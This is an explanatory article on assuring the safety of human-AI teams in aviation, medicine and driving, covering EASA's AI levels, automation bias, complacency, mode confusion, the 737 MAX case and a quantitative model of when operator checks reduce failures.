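# Safety assurance of human-AI teams in safety-critical operations

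## What is a human-AI team, and what does it mean to assure its safety?

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that work interdependently toward a shared goal. The operator is the person who works with the AI during the task, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a clinician or a driver. Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a human-AI team, that system includes the AI, the operator, the interface between them, and the procedures they follow. Assurance has to treat these as one unit, the combined system. The subject draws on safety engineering and on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other.

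### A landing sequence at a busy airport

On 21 December 2023, a Boeing 787 with 301 people on board broke off its approach to Birmingham Airport after a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew declared a fuel emergency. According to *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the controller who took over the aircraft knew of the emergency but put another aircraft, already on the radio frequency, ahead of it. The 787 flew 53 nautical miles before it landed, compared with the 25 an earlier controller had given the crew. It landed with 1,250 kg of fuel, below its final reserve of 1,911 kg, which is enough for 30 minutes of holding. The extra distance used about 400 kg, so the aircraft would have landed below its reserve even on the shorter route, but by much less. The landing caused no injuries. Birmingham's air traffic unit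 said the chance to put the 787 first was missed because of complex traffic and a high workload.

The incident involved no AI. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, based an imagined case on it, in which an AI system recommends to the controller where to place an unplanned arrival in the landing sequence. A correct recommendation would not have been enough to ensure that the system helped the Birmingham controller, even though it appears to offer what the controller needed.

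Larwood and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that a system produces an acceptable response to an input from a given distribution. This definition does not account for the controller or the time available. They then list what can go wrong when the controller reads the recommendation: the sequence may keep changing, the controller may not understand it, or the controller may need more time to think it through than the traffic allows. In the last two cases, even an entirely correct recommendation can bring no benefit.

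If this happens often, the controller may begin to ignore the system's good advice along with its bad, which Larwood and colleagues class as disuse. The controller may also accept recommendations without understanding them, which removes the human check. They class this as misuse. Either can produce an interaction failure, a hazardous outcome that arises from how the operator and AI act on each other, even if each works as designed. The case is a thought exercise with no data from real controllers, so it shows one way an accurate AI can fail to make an operation safer, but not how often that happens.

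### What counts as a team

Researchers disagree about how demanding the definition of a human-AI team should be. Some definitions require the AI to act as a team member, with abilities that complement the person's, roles that adapt during the work and a shared awareness of the situation. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) compared such definitions with the teams studied in experiments. They searched three databases for work up to April 2025 and narrowed 552 results to 53 experimental papers, which contained 54 studies. They then coded each study with a taxonomy that psychologists had developed for human teams, and sorted the studies into types by four characteristics: how members' tasks depended on each other, whether members could swap roles, who led, and how communication flowed. Five types, each with at least three studies, covered 42 of the 54 studies.

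| Team type | Studies | Members | How the work runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | One acts, then the other, in different roles; usually the AI advises and the person decides | A person labels a photograph after seeing the AI's label |
| Ad hoc Dependency | 11 | Three or more | All work together in different roles and share the lead | A pilot, a photographer and an AI navigator fly a reconnaissance mission |
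| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | They go back and forth in different roles under one leader; usually neither can finish alone | A person and an AI-controlled drone search for hostages |
| Paired Equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | They go back and forth in the same role and share the lead | A person and an AI play on the same side in the video game *Rocket League* |
| Group Equanimity | 3 | Three or more | All work together in the same role and share the lead | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

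AI Assistant and Paired Equanimity teams both pair one person with one AI, but they differ on all four characteristics. A finding about how two players take turns leading has no obvious use where a controller always makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli conclude that results from one type of team may not transfer to another, and that reviews that pool the types can lose important differences. They base this on how the teams are organised, and did not test whether the same experiment gives the same result across several types. One of the two researchers did all the screening and coding, and the search missed work under related names such as human-autonomy teaming.

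The make-up of the sample is a larger problem for safety-critical work. Games were the most common application (ten papers), followed by classification tasks (eight) and aviation, military or space settings (seven). Only one study was set in healthcare. Researchers can use a quiz or video game to isolate a question about teamwork, but the players do not face the consequences that clinicians and pilots face.

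Hughes and Habli also ask when an AI stops being a tool and becomes a teammate. A narrower definition of a team, requiring an AI with unique abilities that people perceive as a teammate, would exclude 25 of the 54 studies, including every AI Assistant study. The broad definition is more useful for safety assurance because an operator can make a serious mistake by following an AI that is only a tool. The imagined landing-sequence system is an AI Assistant.

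### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by who makes the decisions and who carries them out. Its March 2024 concept paper, which gives early guidance to companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation, sets out three levels with two parts each. The Level 2B example below is from EASA, and the others are illustrations.

- Level 1A, human augmentation: the AI helps the operator to take in and analyse information. A controller's screen might highlight the aircraft with the least fuel.
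- Level 1B, cognitive assistance: the AI helps the operator to choose a decision or action, but the operator takes every decision and carries out every action. The landing-sequence system works this way.
- Level 2A, cooperation: the AI carries out some actions to help the operator reach the operator's own goal, under a division of tasks that its designers fixed in advance. A controller might settle the landing sequence and leave the system to send routine speed instructions.
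- Level 2B, collaboration: operator and AI work towards a shared goal and can redistribute tasks between them as the situation changes. During a descent, the AI manages speed through the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim.
- Level 3, advanced automation: the AI has full authority to make and carry out decisions. A system might direct drone traffic by itself with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or with nobody involved (3B).

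At Level 2, the operator can override the AI at any time and remains accountable for the operation. Cooperation needs little communication beyond feedback on what the AI is doing, but collaboration depends on communication because a pilot who does not know which tasks the AI is currently handling may neglect a task or interfere with the AI's work.

EASA has since changed its terms. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the operator may be remote or absent. In September EASA (2026) presented four levels to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. The lowest is now Level 0, "non-decisional information automation", for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with an operator or a link to decisions. Level 2 as a whole, which EASA called "human-AI teaming" in 2024, is now called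 "human-AI cooperation or collaboration". A blog summary of the June draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that "human-AI teaming" now refers only to Level 2B. EASA is developing rules on this subject, and the terms may change again.

Regulators and researchers therefore use different terms for the same arrangement. In the largest group of experiments, a controller with a sequencing assistant counts as a human-AI team, while EASA classifies it as a Level 1B application. A low level does not mean a low risk, because a bad sequence at Level 1B still reaches the aircraft if the controller adopts it.

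### Hazards, operating conditions and safety cases

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as an aircraft short of fuel with other traffic ahead of it. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. An AI may reduce the risk from one hazard and introduce another hazard. For instance, a sequencing assistant could keep a controller from overlooking fuel emergencies but also distract the controller from the radar at a bad moment.

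Any claim about risk holds only under certain conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developers built it to work in. For the landing-sequence assistant, it might specify the number of runways, the range of winds, the types of aircraft and the volume of traffic. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" for the more detailed conditions of the machine learning part.

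These limits matter because an AI can become less accurate outside them. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) cites a study of skin lesions in which the AI classified images similar to its training data more accurately than clinicians did, but its performance dropped significantly on images from outside the training set. A warning at the edge of the domain would help operators, but as Larwood and colleagues point out, a system may have difficulty detecting that edge, and how to validate such a domain remains an open research question. On the morning of the Birmingham incident, high winds had diverted aircraft to other airports. A sequencing assistant would have faced unusual traffic when the controllers had the least time to check its output.

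A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Some risk remains in an acceptably safe system, and the evidence has to cover only the stated use and environment. Someone must also decide what the system includes, and practice differs even within aviation. EASA notes that European air traffic regulation defines a functional system as "a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment", while a standard for airborne systems refers to inter-related items that perform a function. The air traffic definition includes the controller from the start. A cockpit safety case that covers only the equipment has to account for the pilot in some other way.

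EASA asks applicants for a description of operations from the operator's point of view that covers the division of tasks and the situations in which the AI performs worse than expected. Without that description, an assessor cannot tell whether the operator has the time and information that the safety case assumes.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an operator's attitude towards depending on the AI when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the operator does, such as accepting the AI's output or leaving it in control. An overloaded controller may doubt a recommendation but accept it anyway because there is no time to work out an alternative. A clinician may trust a diagnostic system but not use its output because hospital procedure requires a second human reading. In both cases, an assessor who inferred reliance from a trust questionnaire would be wrong.

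Trustworthiness is how much an AI deserves to be relied on for a given task in given conditions. Operators have calibrated trust when their trust matches the AI's reliability in the current situation. EASA lists both over-trust and under-trust among the challenges that AI brings to aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what the automation fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. More trust is therefore not always better. If the landing-sequence system becomes unreliable in high winds, a controller who trusts it less in those conditions is better calibrated.

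TIGARS, one of the research projects that Preston and colleagues reviewed, applied this distinction to automated road vehicles. Its researchers held that a safety argument should establish how much trust the environment requires, whether the vehicle is trustworthy enough to deploy, and whether it will remain so when the environment changes. Evidence that passengers or drivers like the vehicle does not establish any of these.

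Safety arguments often depend on human oversight, which means monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. In a vehicle or an aircraft, the intervention may be a takeover, in which the operator resumes control from the automation. Oversight and takeover both require the operator's attention, skill and time. EASA's September paper states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and calls for a role that is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

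### How often assurance looks beyond the AI

Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 demonstrator projects to see how far this wider view had been put into practice. The projects came from a University of York programme on the assurance of AI, robots and autonomous systems. Seven were in health and social care, four concerned road vehicles, three were maritime, and the rest were in aviation, manufacturing, mining, space, farming and quarrying. Only one had applied a method for understanding the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools and organisation that the AI would join.

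That project, ASSIST, adapted an AI platform from a pilot in Copenhagen for the Welsh ambulance service. Its researchers observed and interviewed people, then organised the results using SEIPS, a model from patient safety research with six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the physical environment and the external environment. The researchers used the model to recommend how the service should use the AI.

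Other projects did pay attention to people. Many consulted stakeholders, and a few used hazard analysis methods that cover interactions between parts of a system. One project called its framework human-centred, but its main product was a neural network that predicts how drivers will behave when they take over control of the vehicle. Although the project involved users in the evaluation, Preston and colleagues judged that it lacked a human-centred basis because it did not start from the whole setting. Researchers working on fruit-picking robots scored hazards by severity, but Preston and colleagues could not tell whether those researchers had considered the full system.

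One in 22 is low, but it does not measure the whole field, because all the projects came from a single programme and several set out to develop a technique rather than to prepare a product for use. Preston and colleagues also made their assessment after the projects had ended. They identified places where a wider method might have found more hazards, but did not repeat the analyses to check. The Birmingham incident suggests what such a method could find. The emergency aircraft passed from one controller to another during a surge of diverted traffic, and a competing aircraft was already on the second controller's frequency. A test of a sequencing system's accuracy would include none of these conditions unless someone had first studied how the controllers work.

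## How do people and AI fail together?

Human factors researchers often sort these failures with a scheme that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley published in 1997 for automation in general. It has four terms:

- Use is the operator's decision to switch automation on or off.
- Misuse is relying on automation more than its performance warrants.
- Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped.
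- Abuse is a decision by designers or managers to automate a task without enough regard for the effect on the people who work with it.

Automation bias and complacency are forms of misuse, while rejecting good advice is disuse. Loss of awareness and mode confusion are harder to classify. The operator makes the visible mistake, but often because the design hid what the automation was doing, so one accident can involve both misuse by the operator and abuse by the designer.

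### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, an operator whose aid detects most problems starts to wait for its alerts instead of scanning the instruments. When the aid misses a problem, nobody acts. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong instruction from the aid and takes a harmful action that the available evidence contradicts. The operator may not check the instruments, may discount what they show, or may look at them without taking in the reading.

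*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students flew a simple computer simulation. They tracked a moving circle with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map. They had to respond to 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Aviation Today (2000) describes the same 80-student design in its account of *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, the 1999 paper by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick.

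| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no alert | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. (Skitka's discussion puts success on the unannounced events at 65%, but the average number missed implies 59%, which is also the figure that fits the total.)

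The aid improved the students' overall score but made them much worse on the 12 events it got wrong. They gained about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about six on those 12. The aid would therefore do net harm if an error on one of the 12 were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary event. An average accuracy score can't show whether the aid does net harm, because it counts every event equally.

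The participants were students working for course credit, and an aid that fails on 12 events in 100 is far less reliable than approved cockpit equipment. But students without the aid caught nearly all of the events that students with it missed, so those events were not simply hard to notice.

### Complacency

Complacency means monitoring automation too little because it seems to be working. It concerns the operator's attention, while automation bias concerns the decision that follows. Complacency usually develops when the operator has other work to do. After the automation has performed well for a long time, the operator checks it less often and then misses a failure that happens between checks.

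An operator can sensibly leave some outputs of a reliable system unchecked, because verifying every one would mean neglecting everything else. Checking is inadequate only when it is less frequent than the system's error rate and the possible harm justify. An investigator who knows only that the operator missed a failure cannot tell whether complacency was the cause.

Operators who underrate an AI may still fail to check it. In Skitka's questionnaire, the students as a group estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still relied on it too much when it failed. However, students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, and those who felt that it took over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more.

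In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with the co-pilot told to help monitor the same events. The pairs did no better than the individuals. The overall average was 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 of commission, out of six possible errors of each kind. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect, and neither did training that told students they must verify. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut errors of commission to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but left errors of omission unchanged. This is probably because trained people can check a wrong instruction but have no cue to check anything when an alert is missing.

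### Clinicians given wrong advice

The best-known medical demonstration of automation bias is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They also saw a rating for each mammogram that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had prepared these ratings themselves, making the first ten correct to establish the product's credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

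Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at rating mammograms, and experience reduced this effect without removing it. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The AI product was fictitious and its error rate was high, so these figures describe how radiologists respond to wrong advice but cannot be used to predict how often a real product would mislead them.

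A later mammography study suggests how the error arises. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detects) fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also fixed their eyes on the images less and for shorter periods. This fits the first explanation of automation bias, that people look less carefully, better than the idea that they see the evidence and overrule it.

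Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning such models. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

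The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Part of the difference between the groups could be due to help that the second group did not receive, rather than harm from the bad advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) helps separate deference to an AI from mistakes that person and AI would have made independently. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them only in some, chosen at random. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where it was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. Much of the apparent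 deference was therefore a mistake the doctor would have made without seeing the suggestion. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study leaves open how much the visible advice misled doctors. Doctors also did better with assistance, listing the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. The company that makes the assistant is among the paper's listed affiliations.

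The reasons that accompany an answer can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that a citation supported the model, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The difference is large, but it does not prove that the citations caused the change, because the study did not assign them at random and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously.

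In some experiments, people do not simply follow bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The AI, which was not a language model, performed poorly on these cases, and following its recommendation every time would have given an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw its single recommended treatment chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, but the difference was not significant.

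The physicians in that experiment did show automation bias. They picked the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when unaided, and the increase was similar whether the advice was good or poor. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as one with slightly more fluid, and these adjusted plans were often optimal. A radiologist or pilot who must accept or reject an alert within seconds has less room to correct a bad recommendation than an expert with a range of options.

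Warnings aimed at specific cases may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, with errors in three. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

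### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who hands a task to automation is "out of the loop" and can lose this awareness even while paying attention. For example, someone watching a vehicle steer itself gets less information than someone steering it, who feels how it responds to each movement. The operator's understanding of the situation gradually goes out of date. If the automation then fails or hands back control, the operator has to update that understanding before choosing an action, and there may not be enough time to do both. At 70 miles per hour, a driver who spends five seconds working out what is happening travels more than 150 metres.

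Even a skilled operator can fail to take over safely from an automated system if they aren't aware of what is happening. Investigations of fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system have had to consider this problem. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that long reliance on automation can also erode the skill a takeover requires.

Alarms meant to make operators aware of a problem can delay their understanding of it. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blockage from the series of failure messages on the display or connect the messages with the right procedure.

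Mode confusion is a narrower failure. Many automated systems respond differently to the same input depending on their mode. An operator who misses a mode change, or forgets which mode is active, can give an input that would have been right in the other mode. For example, a cockpit knob might set the descent as an angle in one mode and as a vertical speed in another. A pilot who wants a 3.3-degree descent dials in 3.3, but the system is in vertical-speed mode and begins to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would lose only about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft is descending about four times as fast as the pilot intended. The knob and the autopilot have both worked as designed. The pilot can recover if the display makes the active mode obvious, or if the pilot notices the wrong descent rate in time. Arrangements such as EASA's Level 2B, in which tasks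 can move between pilot and AI, create more opportunities for this mistake.

### Rejecting good advice

Disuse can begin with false alarms, visible mistakes, or unclear recommendations like those in the landing-sequence case. The operator learns to discount the system and then fails to act on a correct warning.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)*, an experiment on different ways of presenting AI advice, the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. An override was therefore more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, partly because most of the advice was correct. Participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could only weakly tell the two apart. They were right to follow or override the AI in about 64% of trials,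 and following it every time would have raised that to 75%.

Changing the interface made participants accept more advice, both correct and wrong, but made them no better at spotting errors. Under one presentation, they followed 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. Under another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. A designer who measures only how often people accept correct advice would count this as an improvement and overlook the extra errors they missed.

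Disuse and misuse can appear in the same people. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study sometimes abandoned correct answers to follow wrong advice, but they also failed to adopt the model's correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have fixed their mistake. Whether overriding the AI more often helps depends on who is more accurate on the cases in question. The physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study would have done much worse if they had always followed the AI, while the participants in the presentation experiment would have done better.

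### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Ejere and killed all 157. The automation involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), contained no AI, but Boeing's safety assessment relied on an untested assumption about what pilots would do, and an assessment of an AI system could do the same.

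The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assessment in 2019, using the preliminary reports on the accidents. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The system acted during manual flight with the flaps retracted, when either of two sensors showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

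Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This rating determined how demanding the system's safety requirements would be. In choosing it, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement, counter it with the controls, recognise a runaway stabiliser if it continued, and follow the procedure for that failure, which includes switching off the electric trim. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to make assumptions of this kind.

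Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. The tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not reproduce a faulty sensor, so the pilots had only one problem to identify. On the accident flights, a false sensor reading activated MCAS and also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These warnings pointed the crews to different procedures.

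Three crews experienced the fault, and they responded in three different ways:

- On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim. The captain switched it back on, the problem returned, and the captain switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.
- On the Lion Air accident flight, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes and then retracted them. MCAS then moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but did not fully counter the last few.
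- The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches after the second movement, and the flight data suggest that they used them. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the data suggest that the electric trim was on again. MCAS acted once more and the nose dropped.

None of these responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB concluded that the assessment had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts affect pilots. It also noted that design, training and previous experience can all affect how a crew responds.

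In Parasuraman and Riley's terms this was abuse, although the NTSB does not use the word. Boeing counted the pilots as a protection against the hazard, but tested their response in easier conditions than they would face in service. The rating depended on that test, and the safety requirements depended on the rating. Anyone who assesses an AI system can make the same mistake by showing operators a single wrong output in a quiet room, if the fault that causes it in service would also disturb other displays and add to their workload.

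The gap extended beyond Boeing. A joint FAA-industry study had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond, and to require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that a failure could set off.

### A driver who overrode the automation

Conversely, a crash can follow when an operator overrides the automation. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, killing a person inside and slightly injuring the driver. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that leaves the driver fully responsible. Data from the car showed that the driver then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The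 street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on. The speed limit was 30 miles per hour, and the car was travelling at more than 70 when it crashed.

Condon (2026) of the Associated Press reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. This is consistent with the car's data, because the driver had engaged the system before overriding it. Condon wrote that the finding suggested the software was not to blame, but the NTSB's preliminary account of 15 July did not say this and gave no probable cause.

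The account also does not explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. The driver might have mistaken it for the brake, misunderstood what the system was doing (mode confusion) or pressed it deliberately. Mode confusion would call for a clearer display, while a pedal mistake might call for a limit on sudden acceleration towards an obstacle. The crash does not belong under misuse or disuse until investigators establish the reason. It shows that an override can let an operator's error directly affect the vehicle, so a safety case that relies on the override for protection also has to treat it as a possible hazard.

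## When does a human check make the combined system safer?

An operator who checks an AI's output can correct its errors, but can also replace a right output with a wrong one. The check makes the combined system safer only if it removes more harm than it adds. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set out the arithmetic for cases where the operator has the final say. They separate the cases the AI gets wrong from those it gets right, and count how often the operator fails in each group:

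P(failure) = P(AI wrong) × P(operator fails, given AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(operator fails, given AI right)

The formula holds no matter how the operator and the AI influence each other. It uses three numbers: the AI's error rate, the operator's miss rate (the share of the AI's errors that the operator lets through) and the operator's spoil rate (the share of the AI's correct outputs after which the operator still fails).

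### A worked example

Suppose an AI errs in 5% of cases and a person working alone errs in 10%. Multiplying the two rates to get a 0.5% error rate for the pair assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's and that the pair settles on the right answer whenever either of them has it.

Now suppose the operator, when measured with the AI in use, misses half of the AI's errors and changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. The pair's failure rate is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 3.45%. This is almost seven times the first estimate, but still lower than the rate for the AI or the person alone.

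If the same operator checks a better AI, one that errs in only 0.5% of cases, the failure rate falls from 3.45% to 0.005 × 0.5 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 1.25%. This is still higher than the 0.5% failure rate of the AI alone, because the operator catches an error in 0.25% of cases but adds one in almost 1%.

The check breaks even with the AI alone when the errors it catches equal the errors it adds:

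AI error rate × (1 − miss rate) = (1 − AI error rate) × spoil rate

If the operator misses 50% of the AI's errors and spoils 1% of its right answers, the check removes as many errors as it adds when the AI errs in just under 2% of cases. Below that rate, the check adds more errors than it removes. For the check to help with the AI that errs in 0.5% of cases, this operator would have to spoil fewer than one right answer in 400. If the AI erred in more than about 18% of cases, the pair would fail more often than the operator working alone, who errs in 10% of cases.

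These limits assume that the operator behaves the same way whatever the AI's error rate. Strigini and colleagues warn that a more dependable tool may make people complacent, which would raise the operator's miss rate as the AI improves. The formula's predictions are therefore more reliable for small changes to the AI than for large ones.

### Errors that coincide

Even a person and an AI who never see each other's answers can fail together, because some cases are hard for both. On any single case their errors may be independent, so the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates for that case. Averaging over all the cases adds a term:

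P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(person wrong) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the two error rates rise and fall together from case to case. Suppose one case in ten is hard for the same AI and person, whose average error rates are 5% and 10%. The AI errs on 32% of the hard cases and 2% of the others, and the person errs on 55% and 5%. Both are then wrong in 1.85% of cases, compared with 0.5% if their errors were independent. The covariance is the difference, 1.35 percentage points, and almost all the joint errors fall on the hard cases.

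The covariance can also be negative, if the human and the AI each tend to be right where the other is wrong. Engineers call such differences diversity and use them in redundant systems to make two components less likely to fail on the same input. Strigini and colleagues point out that an aid that is very good at the cases people find hardest could be worth having even if it is much worse at most others. A developer who tunes the AI for average accuracy may miss this benefit.

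There is some evidence that people and AI make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people answered 3,957 questions that ranged from fact-checking to spotting unsafe plans made by AI agents. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, which is far from independence but lower than the 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI models outperformed groups made up of only people or only AI models.

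Diversity between people and an AI helps only if someone can pick the right answer when the two disagree. Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of questions where the people are right and the AI is wrong, and the risk as the share where the reverse is true. For Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Letting the people decide every question would therefore have lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%, while always picking the right answer when the two disagreed would have raised it to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried to use confidence scores to choose between the answers. Across 260 combinations of task, score and AI, the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the people or the AI alone.

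### Computer-aided mammography

Strigini and colleagues developed their model for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms so that clinicians don't overlook a cancer. The designers intended clinicians to examine the films before looking at the marks. If clinicians did so, and judged marked areas as carefully as those they had found themselves, the software and the clinician would work as parallel detectors. The researchers doubted that clinicians would keep to this, so they used the more general formula, in which the marks can influence everything the clinician does.

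Strigini and colleagues' numerical example covers only patients who have cancer, so a failure means the reader does not recall a patient for further tests. The values are hypothetical, but the researchers considered their size realistic.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in clinical use | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when the software misses it | 18% | 90% |
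| Reader fails when the software marks it | 14% | 40% |
| Combined system fails | 14.3% | 60.5% |

Overall, the combined system misses 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth would only lower this to 18.7%, because readers detect those cancers almost as well without a correct mark. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are much rarer, would lower it to 17.1%. Even if the software never missed a cancer, the system would still miss 16.6%, because readers sometimes dismiss cancers that the software has marked. Only changing the readers or how they work could reduce that remainder.

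The example also shows why a test result may not carry over to the clinic. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the same readers and software would miss 23.5%.

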